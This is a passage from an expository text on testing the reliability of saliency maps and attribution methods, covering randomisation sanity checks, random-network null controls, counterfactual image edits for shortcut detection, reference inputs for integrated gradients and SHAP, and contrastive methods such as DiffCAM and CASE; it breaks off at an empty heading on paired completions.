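Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but argue that the choice of images could have caused some of the failures. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may do the same. Similar maps then provide little evidence about the attribution method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps explain.

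They therefore designed tasks in which the maps from trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The maps differed visibly with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant one.

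The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It does not show that the method is reliable, because a method can respond to a change of weights without distinguishing between classes. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". Yona and Greenfeld similarly think the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

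Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank attribution methods. They compared it with a test in which they replaced an image's highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did better on this second test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those three on the randomisation test. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP, but their main arguments can be checked without relying on these results.

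One argument is that the randomisation test favours noisy methods. A method does well when its maps from before and after the model is randomised are dissimilar, and two maps of independent random scores are about as dissimilar as possible. A method that outputs random scores therefore gets an excellent result, though it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain their success on the test. The test cannot separate the effect of randomising the model from the effect of noise in the method.

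The other argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to part of the image, such as the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, and a good map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If a neuron has two inputs with activations of 10 and 1, and its weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker input makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer may barely affect the output. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network and found that the logits before and after were strongly correlated. An accurate map should hardly change in this case, so a noisy one would do better on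 the test.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all. They called the test "often overestimated" in the abstract of their paper's 2022 version, but said more mildly in the version published in 2023 that people can overinterpret it.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions to these checks. The *smooth* version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that learned features in the lower layers do not survive. Averaging narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

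The *efficient* version randomises the whole network at once. It calculates the entropy of the histogram of the map's scores before and after, and reports the relative increase. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A random network's map should have less structure, and so higher entropy. However, a histogram ignores position, so the entropy could stay the same even if the highlight moved from a bird's head to its tail.

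Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods and included random attributions for comparison. Even with a fully randomised network, none of the ten reached the entropy of the random attributions. No method was consistently best across datasets and networks.

The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its new image classifier layer by layer, starting from the deepest, and reported the absolute correlation between the maps. The test can support the limited claim that the maps depend on the weights, provided the change in the maps is more than noise.

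### Random networks as a test of one finding

Most of this dispute is about which attribution methods to trust. An investigator can also use random networks to test a single finding, such as the 12% share in the earlier example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to one in a 2009 study, the source of its title. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis that tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

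It recommends applying the whole analysis to a set of randomised networks and counting how many do at least as well as the real one. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

Suppose the region's share reaches 12% in 3 of 100 randomised networks. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small p-value supports the claim that training increased the region's share, but showing that the region matters more in errors requires a comparison between examples. A large p-value does not prove that the trained network does not use the region, because a random network may highlight the same part of the image for other reasons.

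The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of this information is available from the individual words and survives random processing, so a probe can beat chance by using structure that was in the input rather than anything the network learned.

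The result depends on what the investigator randomises. A third experiment in the paper kept a small language model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. Probes then predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This control tests what the upper layers add, whereas randomising the whole model would have tested whether any part of its training mattered.

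The same choice arises with attribution maps, although these experiments do not involve them. A network with random weights throughout is a suitable control for the claim that training made the model attend to snow. If the claim is that the final layers learned to use snow as evidence for "wolf", the investigator should randomise only those layers.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes such controls a precondition for interpreting a model's neurons. It requires nine checks for each new model or set of prompts. Two compare the results with a null, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the results. The other seven measure how much the results depend on choices such as the number and length of the prompts, and their outcomes limit what the researcher may conclude. An investigator could follow the same order for attribution maps by running the random controls on the model before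 looking at any of its errors.

For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing trained and random networks on how well a map's scores match the actual effects of changing the input or the network. This is more informative than region share, because a random network's output can depend on the snow in a photograph, in which case a map that highlights the snow is correct. To check whether it does, the investigator has to change the snow and measure how the output changes.

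## Altered copies and comparison models as controls

The most direct control for a suspected feature is a copy of the same input without it. If a model labels a husky on snow as a wolf, an investigator can replace only the snow with grass, then compare the two outputs and the two maps. The investigator can also keep the input the same and compare the suspect network with one that has learned the task without relying on the feature. Unlike a network with random weights, this comparison model performs the task well.

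### The paired design

In the toy model of wolves and huskies, replacing the snow behind a husky with grass changes the prediction from "wolf" (0.88) to "husky" (0.73). The animal, its pose and the lighting are the same in both photographs. If the edit changed only the snow, the snow must have caused the change in prediction.

Comparing separate groups of images can't show how much a feature changes a model's output, because the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a model gives healthy patients an average pneumonia probability of 0.60 when their X-rays carry a hospital tag and 0.20 when they don't. If erasing the tags lowers the 0.60 to 0.45, the tag accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40 difference. The remaining 0.25 comes from something else about the tagged X-rays, such as the portable machine that took them.

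A fixed network gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so one pair can show that the snow mattered for one prediction, but measuring how often it matters takes many pairs. The change in the logit difference is usually more informative than the change in probability. A fall of 3 in the logit difference lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27 if the difference starts at 2, but only from 0.998 to 0.95 if it starts at 6.

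The pair also tests the map. In the toy model, gradient times input gives the snow a score of 3 in the logit difference, which is exactly how much the difference falls when the snow is removed. In a deep network the two numbers can differ. If removing the snow changes the output but the map did not highlight it, the map missed the snow's effect. If the map highlights the snow but the output hardly changes without it, either the map is wrong or the network has other evidence for the same answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that needs only one of two features. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, although the model can use either. To detect this, the investigator has to remove both features, or add each one to an input that has neither.

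### Edits that change something else

The causal argument depends on the edit changing only the suspected feature. If an investigator covers the snow in the photograph with a grey rectangle, the output may change because of the rectangle, which has sharp edges and probably resembles nothing in the training data.

One check is to make the same edit where it shouldn't matter. Suppose blacking out a hospital tag lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.20, and blacking out a patch of the same size in the opposite corner lowers it by 0.15. Then only about 0.05 of the drop is specific to the tag.

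Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit in their work on game-playing networks:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the state of the game, as when a saliency method blurs part of the screen. The game could never produce such a frame, so the network's response to it may mean little.
- A *semantics-preserving* edit changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under test. Mirroring the bricks in Breakout, for example, moves the tunnel but leaves it a tunnel.
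- A *fat-hand* edit, a term from the literature on causal models, also changes something relevant that the investigator meant to leave alone.

To avoid distortions, the team edited the game's state and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set each object's position.

### Saliency claims about game-playing agents

Besides the Breakout claim about tunnels, Atrey and colleagues tested two claims about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For each claim, they first wrote down which concept was salient, what the agent had supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. This step matters because some published claims are too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

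The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The agent may have been using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. To test this, the team altered the displayed score in four ways, by resetting it to zero at intervals, changing it to random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one alteration.

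The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play. They could not show whether a given score would help or harm that play, because similar maps accompanied both good and bad play.

The other claim was that the agent attended to nearby enemies, since enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the team found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made almost no difference to their saliency, with correlations no stronger than 0.063 for any of the five enemies. The first measurement, which required no edited frames, would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim.

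### Edits made by image generators

Photographs have no underlying game state to edit, so recent studies use image generators to make altered copies. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) used an image editor to add glasses to portraits. A model's age estimates then rose by about 7 years on average, though this figure includes the effect of any other changes the editor made to the faces. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) applied generated edits to more localised medical features, such as pacemakers and chest drains.

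*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray in response to a text prompt. The researchers made six copies of each normal X-ray, adding a different finding to each copy, and ran four existing diagnostic models on all seven images. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. With Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass still raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another.

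Two radiology readers assessed 800 of the edited images. They judged 93% realistic, and for the six findings in the main test they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other prompts, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lung tissue, which makes these fat-hand edits. If 40% of the images with an added lung mass also have an enlarged heart, a perfect detector of enlarged hearts should detect one in that 40%, so its higher predictions are not evidence of a shortcut. The unintended heart changes don't as easily explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the predictions for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also contain changes that human readers can't see, and that the readers saw no unedited images for comparison.

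Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, controlled for imperfect edits by testing a series of models. The suspected shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, because patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile and more often have their X-rays taken lying down. The team simulated ten strengths of association between direction and fluid, trained a model at each, and generated copies of X-rays as they would look from the other direction. The answer about fluid changed in 11% of cases for the model trained with no bias and in 47% for the model trained with the strongest bias.

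The 11% is how often the edit changes the answer of a model with no planted bias. Without that figure, an investigator might attribute the whole 47% to the shortcut. The edits sometimes changed more than intended. In a separate evaluation of the generator, a classifier found the intended direction in 99.6% of the edited images but the original fluid status in only 73%, though some of these mismatches may be the classifier's own mistakes. The bias would have been hard to notice without the edits, because on real X-rays the probability that a model ranked a random patient with fluid above one without it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models.

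These tests require a suspected shortcut. Counterfactual explainers can suggest one by searching for a small but meaningful change to the image that alters the model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example in which the explainer made a watermark more opaque and left the relevant feature unchanged, which hints at a shortcut nobody had named beforehand. Someone still has to recognise that the change is irrelevant to the task and check that it isn't an artifact of the generator.

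### Two kinds of input and two kinds of model

A paired edit shows whether a feature affects the output, but not whether an investigator would have discovered that effect from the maps alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues addressed this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by comparing inputs with and without a shortcut feature, both in models that relied on the feature and in models that did not.

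The researchers used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, which the model sorted into five age groups. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

They confirmed each model's reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the feature and that the model did not assign to the affected class, added the feature, and calculated the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the affected class, the score is 0.90. The score is therefore a paired test of the model's outputs. They counted a model as shortcut-reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The design leaves out models that score between these limits, as many real models may.

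| | Normal model | Shortcut-reliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Image without the tag | A | B |
| Image with the tag | C | D |

The three main measures compare maps from these cells:

- *Known-signal detection* compares D with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag when it is there.
- *Cause for concern* compares B with A. This represents an investigator who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's maps look normal.
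- *False alarm* compares C with D. A high value is also bad, because a model that ignores the tag has maps like those of one that relies on it. A variant compares C with the ideal map.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image.

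| Feature and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
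| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag moderately well but located the blur poorly, even in images that contained it. Guided backpropagation detected the tag best but did worst on the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures.

The dog breed results show why the normal model is a necessary control. When a model relied on the tag, its input gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map, but the model that ignored the tag scored 0.76 on the same kind of image. Without the second model, an investigator could easily have taken the 0.71 as evidence of reliance.

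Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the methods can't reveal an unknown shortcut. Guided backpropagation's values of 0.64 to 0.75 with the tag support this. But the other three methods had values of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two models had quite different maps even for images without the tag.

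The results tables don't compare two normal models trained from different random starts, so the cause of these differences is unclear. If the maps from two such models also had a similarity of about 0.37, the difference between normal and shortcut-reliant models wouldn't be evidence that relying on the tag changed the maps. A similarity of 0.80 would mean that relying on the tag had changed them a great deal.

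### Making sure the model uses the feature

Known-signal detection assumes that a correct map highlights only the tag. A high spurious score doesn't quite justify that assumption. It means that adding the tag usually overrides the other evidence, but the model may still use the bones of the hand.

Zhou and colleagues identified this problem in an earlier study, also led by Adebayo, that used images of dogs and birds whose backgrounds predicted the label perfectly. They found that a model trained on those images could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

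Their own datasets avoid the problem by weakening the original evidence. They kept each image's label with probability r and otherwise switched it to the other class, then added an artefact that matched the new label. Without the artefact, no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 80% when r is 0.8. At that setting, a model that ignored the artefact would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right, so a model that does this must be using the artefact.

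When r is 0.5, all of the attribution should fall on the artefact, as in the experiments described earlier. At higher values, the model can also use the original features. For a nearly perfect model, the rules behind SHAP imply that the artefact should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's maps showed the expected fall in the artefact's share as r rose for watermarks, but not for the other artefacts. Making an artefact more visible consistently increased its share only for SHAP with watermarks.

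Zhou and colleagues also count attribution as correct if it falls where an artefact could have been. If every positive image has a watermark along the top edge and every negative image has one along the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. If it does, a map that highlights that edge is correct. Likewise, a good map for an untagged image in the two-by-two design might highlight the empty corner, which would probably puzzle an investigator who doesn't know about the tags.

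Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone analyses the real model. Developers train models that are certain to use a known feature, then check that their chosen method highlights it. One such model may not be enough, because the result can vary between training runs. In an experiment with beer reviews, they trained a network 11 times on data where only the articles (words such as "the") in the first half of each review predicted the label. These articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between training runs was 25.7 percentage points, even though all the networks were over 97% accurate.

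### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcut features.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a predefined concept, or from influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the model's loss for a test image. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

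| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The shortcut model's median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who saw TCAV results and knew what to look for. One would expect this combination to work best, since TCAV tests a named concept. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led uninformed participants to reject the model.

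The maps still seem to have had some effect. Among people who hadn't been warned, those with SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4, a statistically significant difference. The SmoothGrad group gave the normal model 4, so they weren't just more cautious overall. People shown influence functions gave both models a 3. Whole-number medians are coarse, but these suggest that the maps made people doubtful without showing them what was wrong.

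When investigators suspect a particular feature, the paper recommends mapping images that contain it and explaining the score of the class that the feature predicts. A map for any other class, or of an image without the feature, may show nothing unusual even when the method works.

### A classifier in place of the viewer

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the maps may contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people can't see it. They trained a classifier to predict whether a single map came from a shortcut-reliant model or a normal one. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score, and 0.5 is chance.

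For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all from different random starts. They computed maps for these models with integrated gradients, trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each kind. The test used new images as well as new models, so the classifier could not succeed by remembering either.

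The table gives its accuracy on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, with three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The "affected class" is the one that the artefact predicted in training.

| Images behind the maps | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected class, with the artefact | 0.902 | 0.958 | 0.872 |
| Affected class, without it | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.857 |
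| Other classes, with the artefact | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.682 |
| Other classes, without it | 0.590 | 0.689 | 0.610 |

For the square, images that contained the artefact were the most informative, whatever their class. Images of the affected class without the square were nearly as useful, so maps can reveal a shortcut even when the feature is absent from the image. Unaltered images of other classes were much less informative, though still slightly better than chance. In the wolf and husky study, where snow predicted "wolf", this suggests that wolves without snow would be better controls than unrelated animals without snow.

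The ranking may not hold for other data. On 3dshapes, which contains more complex rendered scenes, the classifier scored 1.00 in all four groups with the square and at least 0.98 with the other artefacts. Even a map of an unaltered image from an unrelated class was enough there to identify a shortcut-reliant model.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures, using artificial heat maps whose quality they controlled. Ideal maps and purely random ones had almost the same cause-for-concern value (0.991 and 0.996), but the classifier's accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the random ones. SSIM values are therefore hard to interpret unless the values for random maps in the same setting are also known.

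People might miss what the classifier found because it learned from labelled maps of 140 models, whereas an investigator usually has one model and no examples of what its maps would look like without the shortcut. The classifier could also use faint differences spread over the whole map, while people tend to look for a highlighted object. The artificial ideal maps, which highlighted whatever a person would expect, gave the classifier no information about unaltered images of other classes (0.492). The real maps with the same artefact, a stripe, gave 0.689, so they contained something beyond the expected highlights. Cardozo and colleagues report seeing no obvious sign of it in the 3dshapes maps, but they did not test this with other viewers.

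They also didn't establish what the classifier was detecting. A shortcut makes one class easier to learn, which could alter the model's features for every class and change its maps in ways that don't indicate where the shortcut is. The shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense, because the team trained a separate classifier for each artefact, using models that relied on that artefact. An investigator who has no idea what the shortcut might be can't build this training set.

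An investigator who suspects a particular feature could give human viewers part of the classifier's advantage by training several models on data without that feature. They could then map the same photographs with these models and the suspect model, and ask a colleague to pick out the suspect model's maps. If the colleague can't, the maps may still differ, but the investigator shouldn't claim to have seen a difference.

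## Reference inputs, contrast classes and paired completions

An attribution formula can include its own control. Integrated gradients compares an input with a reference input, SHAP compares it with a background sample, and a logit-difference map compares two possible answers. Changing the comparison can completely change the map even when the model, input and output stay the same, so the comparison should be chosen as carefully as the control examples.

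### Black, blurred and random references

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the reference. If the reference is black, that difference is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no attribution, however much the model depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale image that an Inception network classified correctly, though the attribution map did not highlight the black parts of the whale.

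Suppose a network's killer whale logit is 2w − 2b, where w is the brightness of the white patch behind the whale's eye and b is the brightness of its back, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In a photograph with w = 1 and b = 0, the logit is 2.

| Reference | Logit at the reference | Score for the white patch | Score for the black back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 2 |
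| Mid-grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 2 with every reference, so completeness does not help the investigator choose a reference. If the reference is a single colour, the method cannot credit pixels of that colour.

Zero is not always a neutral value either. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is also 0, the map attributes none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal.

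They discuss several alternatives for images:

- The *farthest possible image* moves every pixel as far from its actual value as the colour range allows. This removes the blind spot, but the reference then contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it no longer represents missing information.
- A *blurred copy* favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. In an even field of snow with a brightness of 0.9, the blurred pixels also have a brightness of 0.9, so the snow scores about zero even if the model relies on it.
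- *Random noise* has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. Averaging the maps from many noise images reduces this problem.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes another compromise, averaging the maps from a black and a white reference. For the killer whale, this gives each patch a score of 1, as the grey reference does. The paper proposes a method that doesn't require choosing a reference.

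According to *GANMEX*, some maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network because most methods use a uniform reference by default. When the reference is black, this is the effect described earlier, which comes from multiplying by the input.

It is hard to establish which reference is best. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several without concluding that any was. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the true class's logit fell. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most, but the blurred reference did equally well when the team replaced the pixels with blurred ones. The test needs its own reference to fill in the removed pixels, so it may favour maps made with the same reference.

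Choosing the reference that gives the most sensible-looking map is risky too. In another of their examples, each image showed a digit, and the brightness of a patch in the corner encoded which digit it was. An edge detector produced the more plausible map because it outlined the digit, but the team removed the patch and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

### A sample of data as the reference

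Investigators can also use real examples as references and average the resulting maps. With integrated gradients, this is called expected gradients. In SHAP, the background set supplies the references. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients with training data as references often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background in an image.

Using a data sample as the reference lets the investigator fit it to the question. In the toy model's map of the logit difference, the snow behind a husky scores 3 if the reference set contains correctly classified huskies on grass, and 0 if it contains correctly classified wolves on snow. The investigator faces the same choice when selecting control examples, but here one map contains the whole comparison, and readers can't interpret it without knowing the reference set.

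Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, make the connection with groups of cases and controls explicit. They average SHAP scores over a foreground group, whose outputs need explaining, and a background group. The averaged scores then add up to

(mean output of the foreground) − (mean output of the background).

Suppose a model gives misclassified huskies an average wolf probability of 0.80 and correctly classified huskies 0.30. With the errors as the foreground and the correct predictions as the background, the attribution scores add up to the difference, 0.50. If snow has a score of 0.35, snow accounts for 70% of the difference between the groups.

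### A background sample that hides a sensitive feature

The background is part of the formula, so whoever chooses it can influence the result. Laberge and colleagues study an audit in which a company's model gives different average outputs for two groups of people. The company claims that the difference comes from acceptable features associated with group membership. The auditor uses SHAP to check whether the model relies on the sensitive feature itself, but the data are private, so the company supplies the samples.

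The team showed that a dishonest company could make the sensitive feature look much less important, without changing the model, by choosing which real people to include in the background sample. In 46 trials with 200 people in each sample, the sensitive feature's attribution fell by a median of about 90% on datasets of criminal offenders and bank customers, and by about 50% on datasets about incomes and local crime. In one example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to ranking sixth.

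The auditor in these trials knew the model's outputs for everyone in the dataset and could test whether the samples' outputs looked like a random selection. The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

A reference input can't be chosen by its output alone, because reference inputs with the same output can lead to different attributions. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + x₂ and the input being explained is (1, 1). The reference inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have a score of 1, but using the first gives all the credit to x₁, while using the second gives it all to x₂.

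Laberge and colleagues manipulated one sensitive feature at a time in most of their work, and their method applies only to the common version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features. Still, an auditor who wants to rely on the attribution should choose the background sample or have someone independent choose it. An honest investigator can also introduce bias by using whatever examples are available. Repeating the analysis with several random background samples shows how much the result depends on the draw, but not whether all the samples came from an unsuitable population.

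### Comparing one example with a group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains how an example differs from a reference group, without using the model's prediction. Like Grad-CAM, it takes a weighted sum of the channels in a network's last convolutional layer, but the weights come from the reference group instead of from gradients.

The method first averages each channel over the image, which turns every image into a list of numbers. It then finds the direction in which the example lies farthest from the group's mean, relative to the spread within the group. The weights are

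w = S⁻¹(z − μ),

where z is the example's list, μ is the group's average list and S describes how the group varies. If the channels vary independently, each weight is proportional to the channel's difference from the mean divided by its variance. A channel that is 2 above the mean with a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.5, while one that is 1 above the mean with a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 4. A small but unusual difference can therefore count for more than a large, ordinary one.

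The meaning of the map depends on the comparison group. Comparing an example with all the other classes shows what sets it apart from them, while comparing it with a single class shows why it does not belong to that class. The example's own class is the most interesting choice for investigating errors. The team compared handwritten zeros that a network had misclassified, mostly as sixes, with the zeros in the training set. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots, which the team suspects are the main causes of the errors.

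This suspicion is reasonable, but the map can't test it. DiffCAM doesn't use the prediction, so it would highlight the same break if the network had classified the digit correctly. It could also highlight a red collar on a husky because few huskies wear one, even if the collar had no effect on any logit. To test the suspicion, an investigator could look for zeros with similar breaks that the network classifies correctly, or close the break and see whether the prediction changes.

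Li and colleagues also measured how well DiffCAM locates abnormalities. On X-rays with pneumonia, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.492, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM. On photographs of objects, it was about as accurate as the best existing method they tested. These results suggest that DiffCAM's maps show what is distinctive about an image, but a classifier may have relied on other features.

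### Why one class rather than another

When a model makes an error, people usually ask why it chose class A rather than class B. With gradient times input, or integrated gradients with a fixed reference, the map of the logit difference is the map of A minus the map of B, so each class's map acts as a control for the other. In the toy model, full snow scores 2 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky", which gives the 3 in the difference map.

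The subtraction has to come before any step that discards negative scores, such as the one in Grad-CAM. If the husky map's −1 were set to 0 first, the difference for snow would be 2 instead of 3, and the evidence against "husky" would be lost.

Without such a contrast, the maps of two competing classes can be hard to tell apart. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested five variants of Grad-CAM and related methods for this problem. For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those the network classified correctly. They then mapped the network's two most probable classes for each image and calculated how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped.

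In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, and two random selections of that size would share about 125. The test allows much more overlap than that, since a method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%, or about 1,250 pixels.

| Network trained on ImageNet | Methods that failed |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM, LayerCAM |
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM, AblationCAM, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM |
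| ConvNeXt-Large | Grad-CAM, AblationCAM |
| DenseNet-201 | None |

Across the four networks, the methods failed to distinguish between competing classes in 10 of 20 combinations of method and network. Williamson and colleagues conclude that most methods fail, which is true for ResNet and VGG but not for the combined results. Every method failed at least once, and Grad-CAM failed on three networks. The p-value was 1 in nine of the ten failures, which indicates that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, not that there were too few images to decide.

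The result also depends on the layer. On DenseNet, all five methods passed with the last convolutional layer, but four failed with the final normalisation layer. Reporting the attribution method without the layer therefore leaves out important information.

Maps can overlap heavily and still be correct, because the two most probable classes are often similar. If they are two kinds of bird, for example, both logits may depend on the bird. In the toy model, the animal correctly scores 2 for both "wolf" and "husky". Maps of random scores would easily pass the test, so a small overlap doesn't show that the maps are right. The test checks whether a single-class map is specific enough to help explain the choice between two classes.

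The team's own method, also called CASE, removes from the predicted class's gradient the part that it shares with the average gradient of the classes most often confused with it. If g is the predicted class's gradient and c is the average for the competing classes, CASE uses

g − ((g · c) / (c · c)) × c.

If we treat the toy model's two inputs as channels, the gradient g for "wolf" is (2, 2) and the gradient c for "husky" is (2, −1). Since g · c is 2 and c · c is 5, CASE subtracts 0.4 × (2, −1) from g and leaves (1.2, 2.4). This reduces the animal's score without cancelling it, and raises the snow's share from 50% in the plain wolf map to 67%. The logit difference subtracts all of c, which cancels the animal's score and raises the snow's share to 100%.

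CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. Removing the pixels it highlighted generally lowered the network's confidence about as much as removing those highlighted by the other methods, though two of the other methods lowered it significantly more on VGG. These tests used only correctly classified images, so they do not show how the methods behave on errors.

### Paired completions of the same prompt

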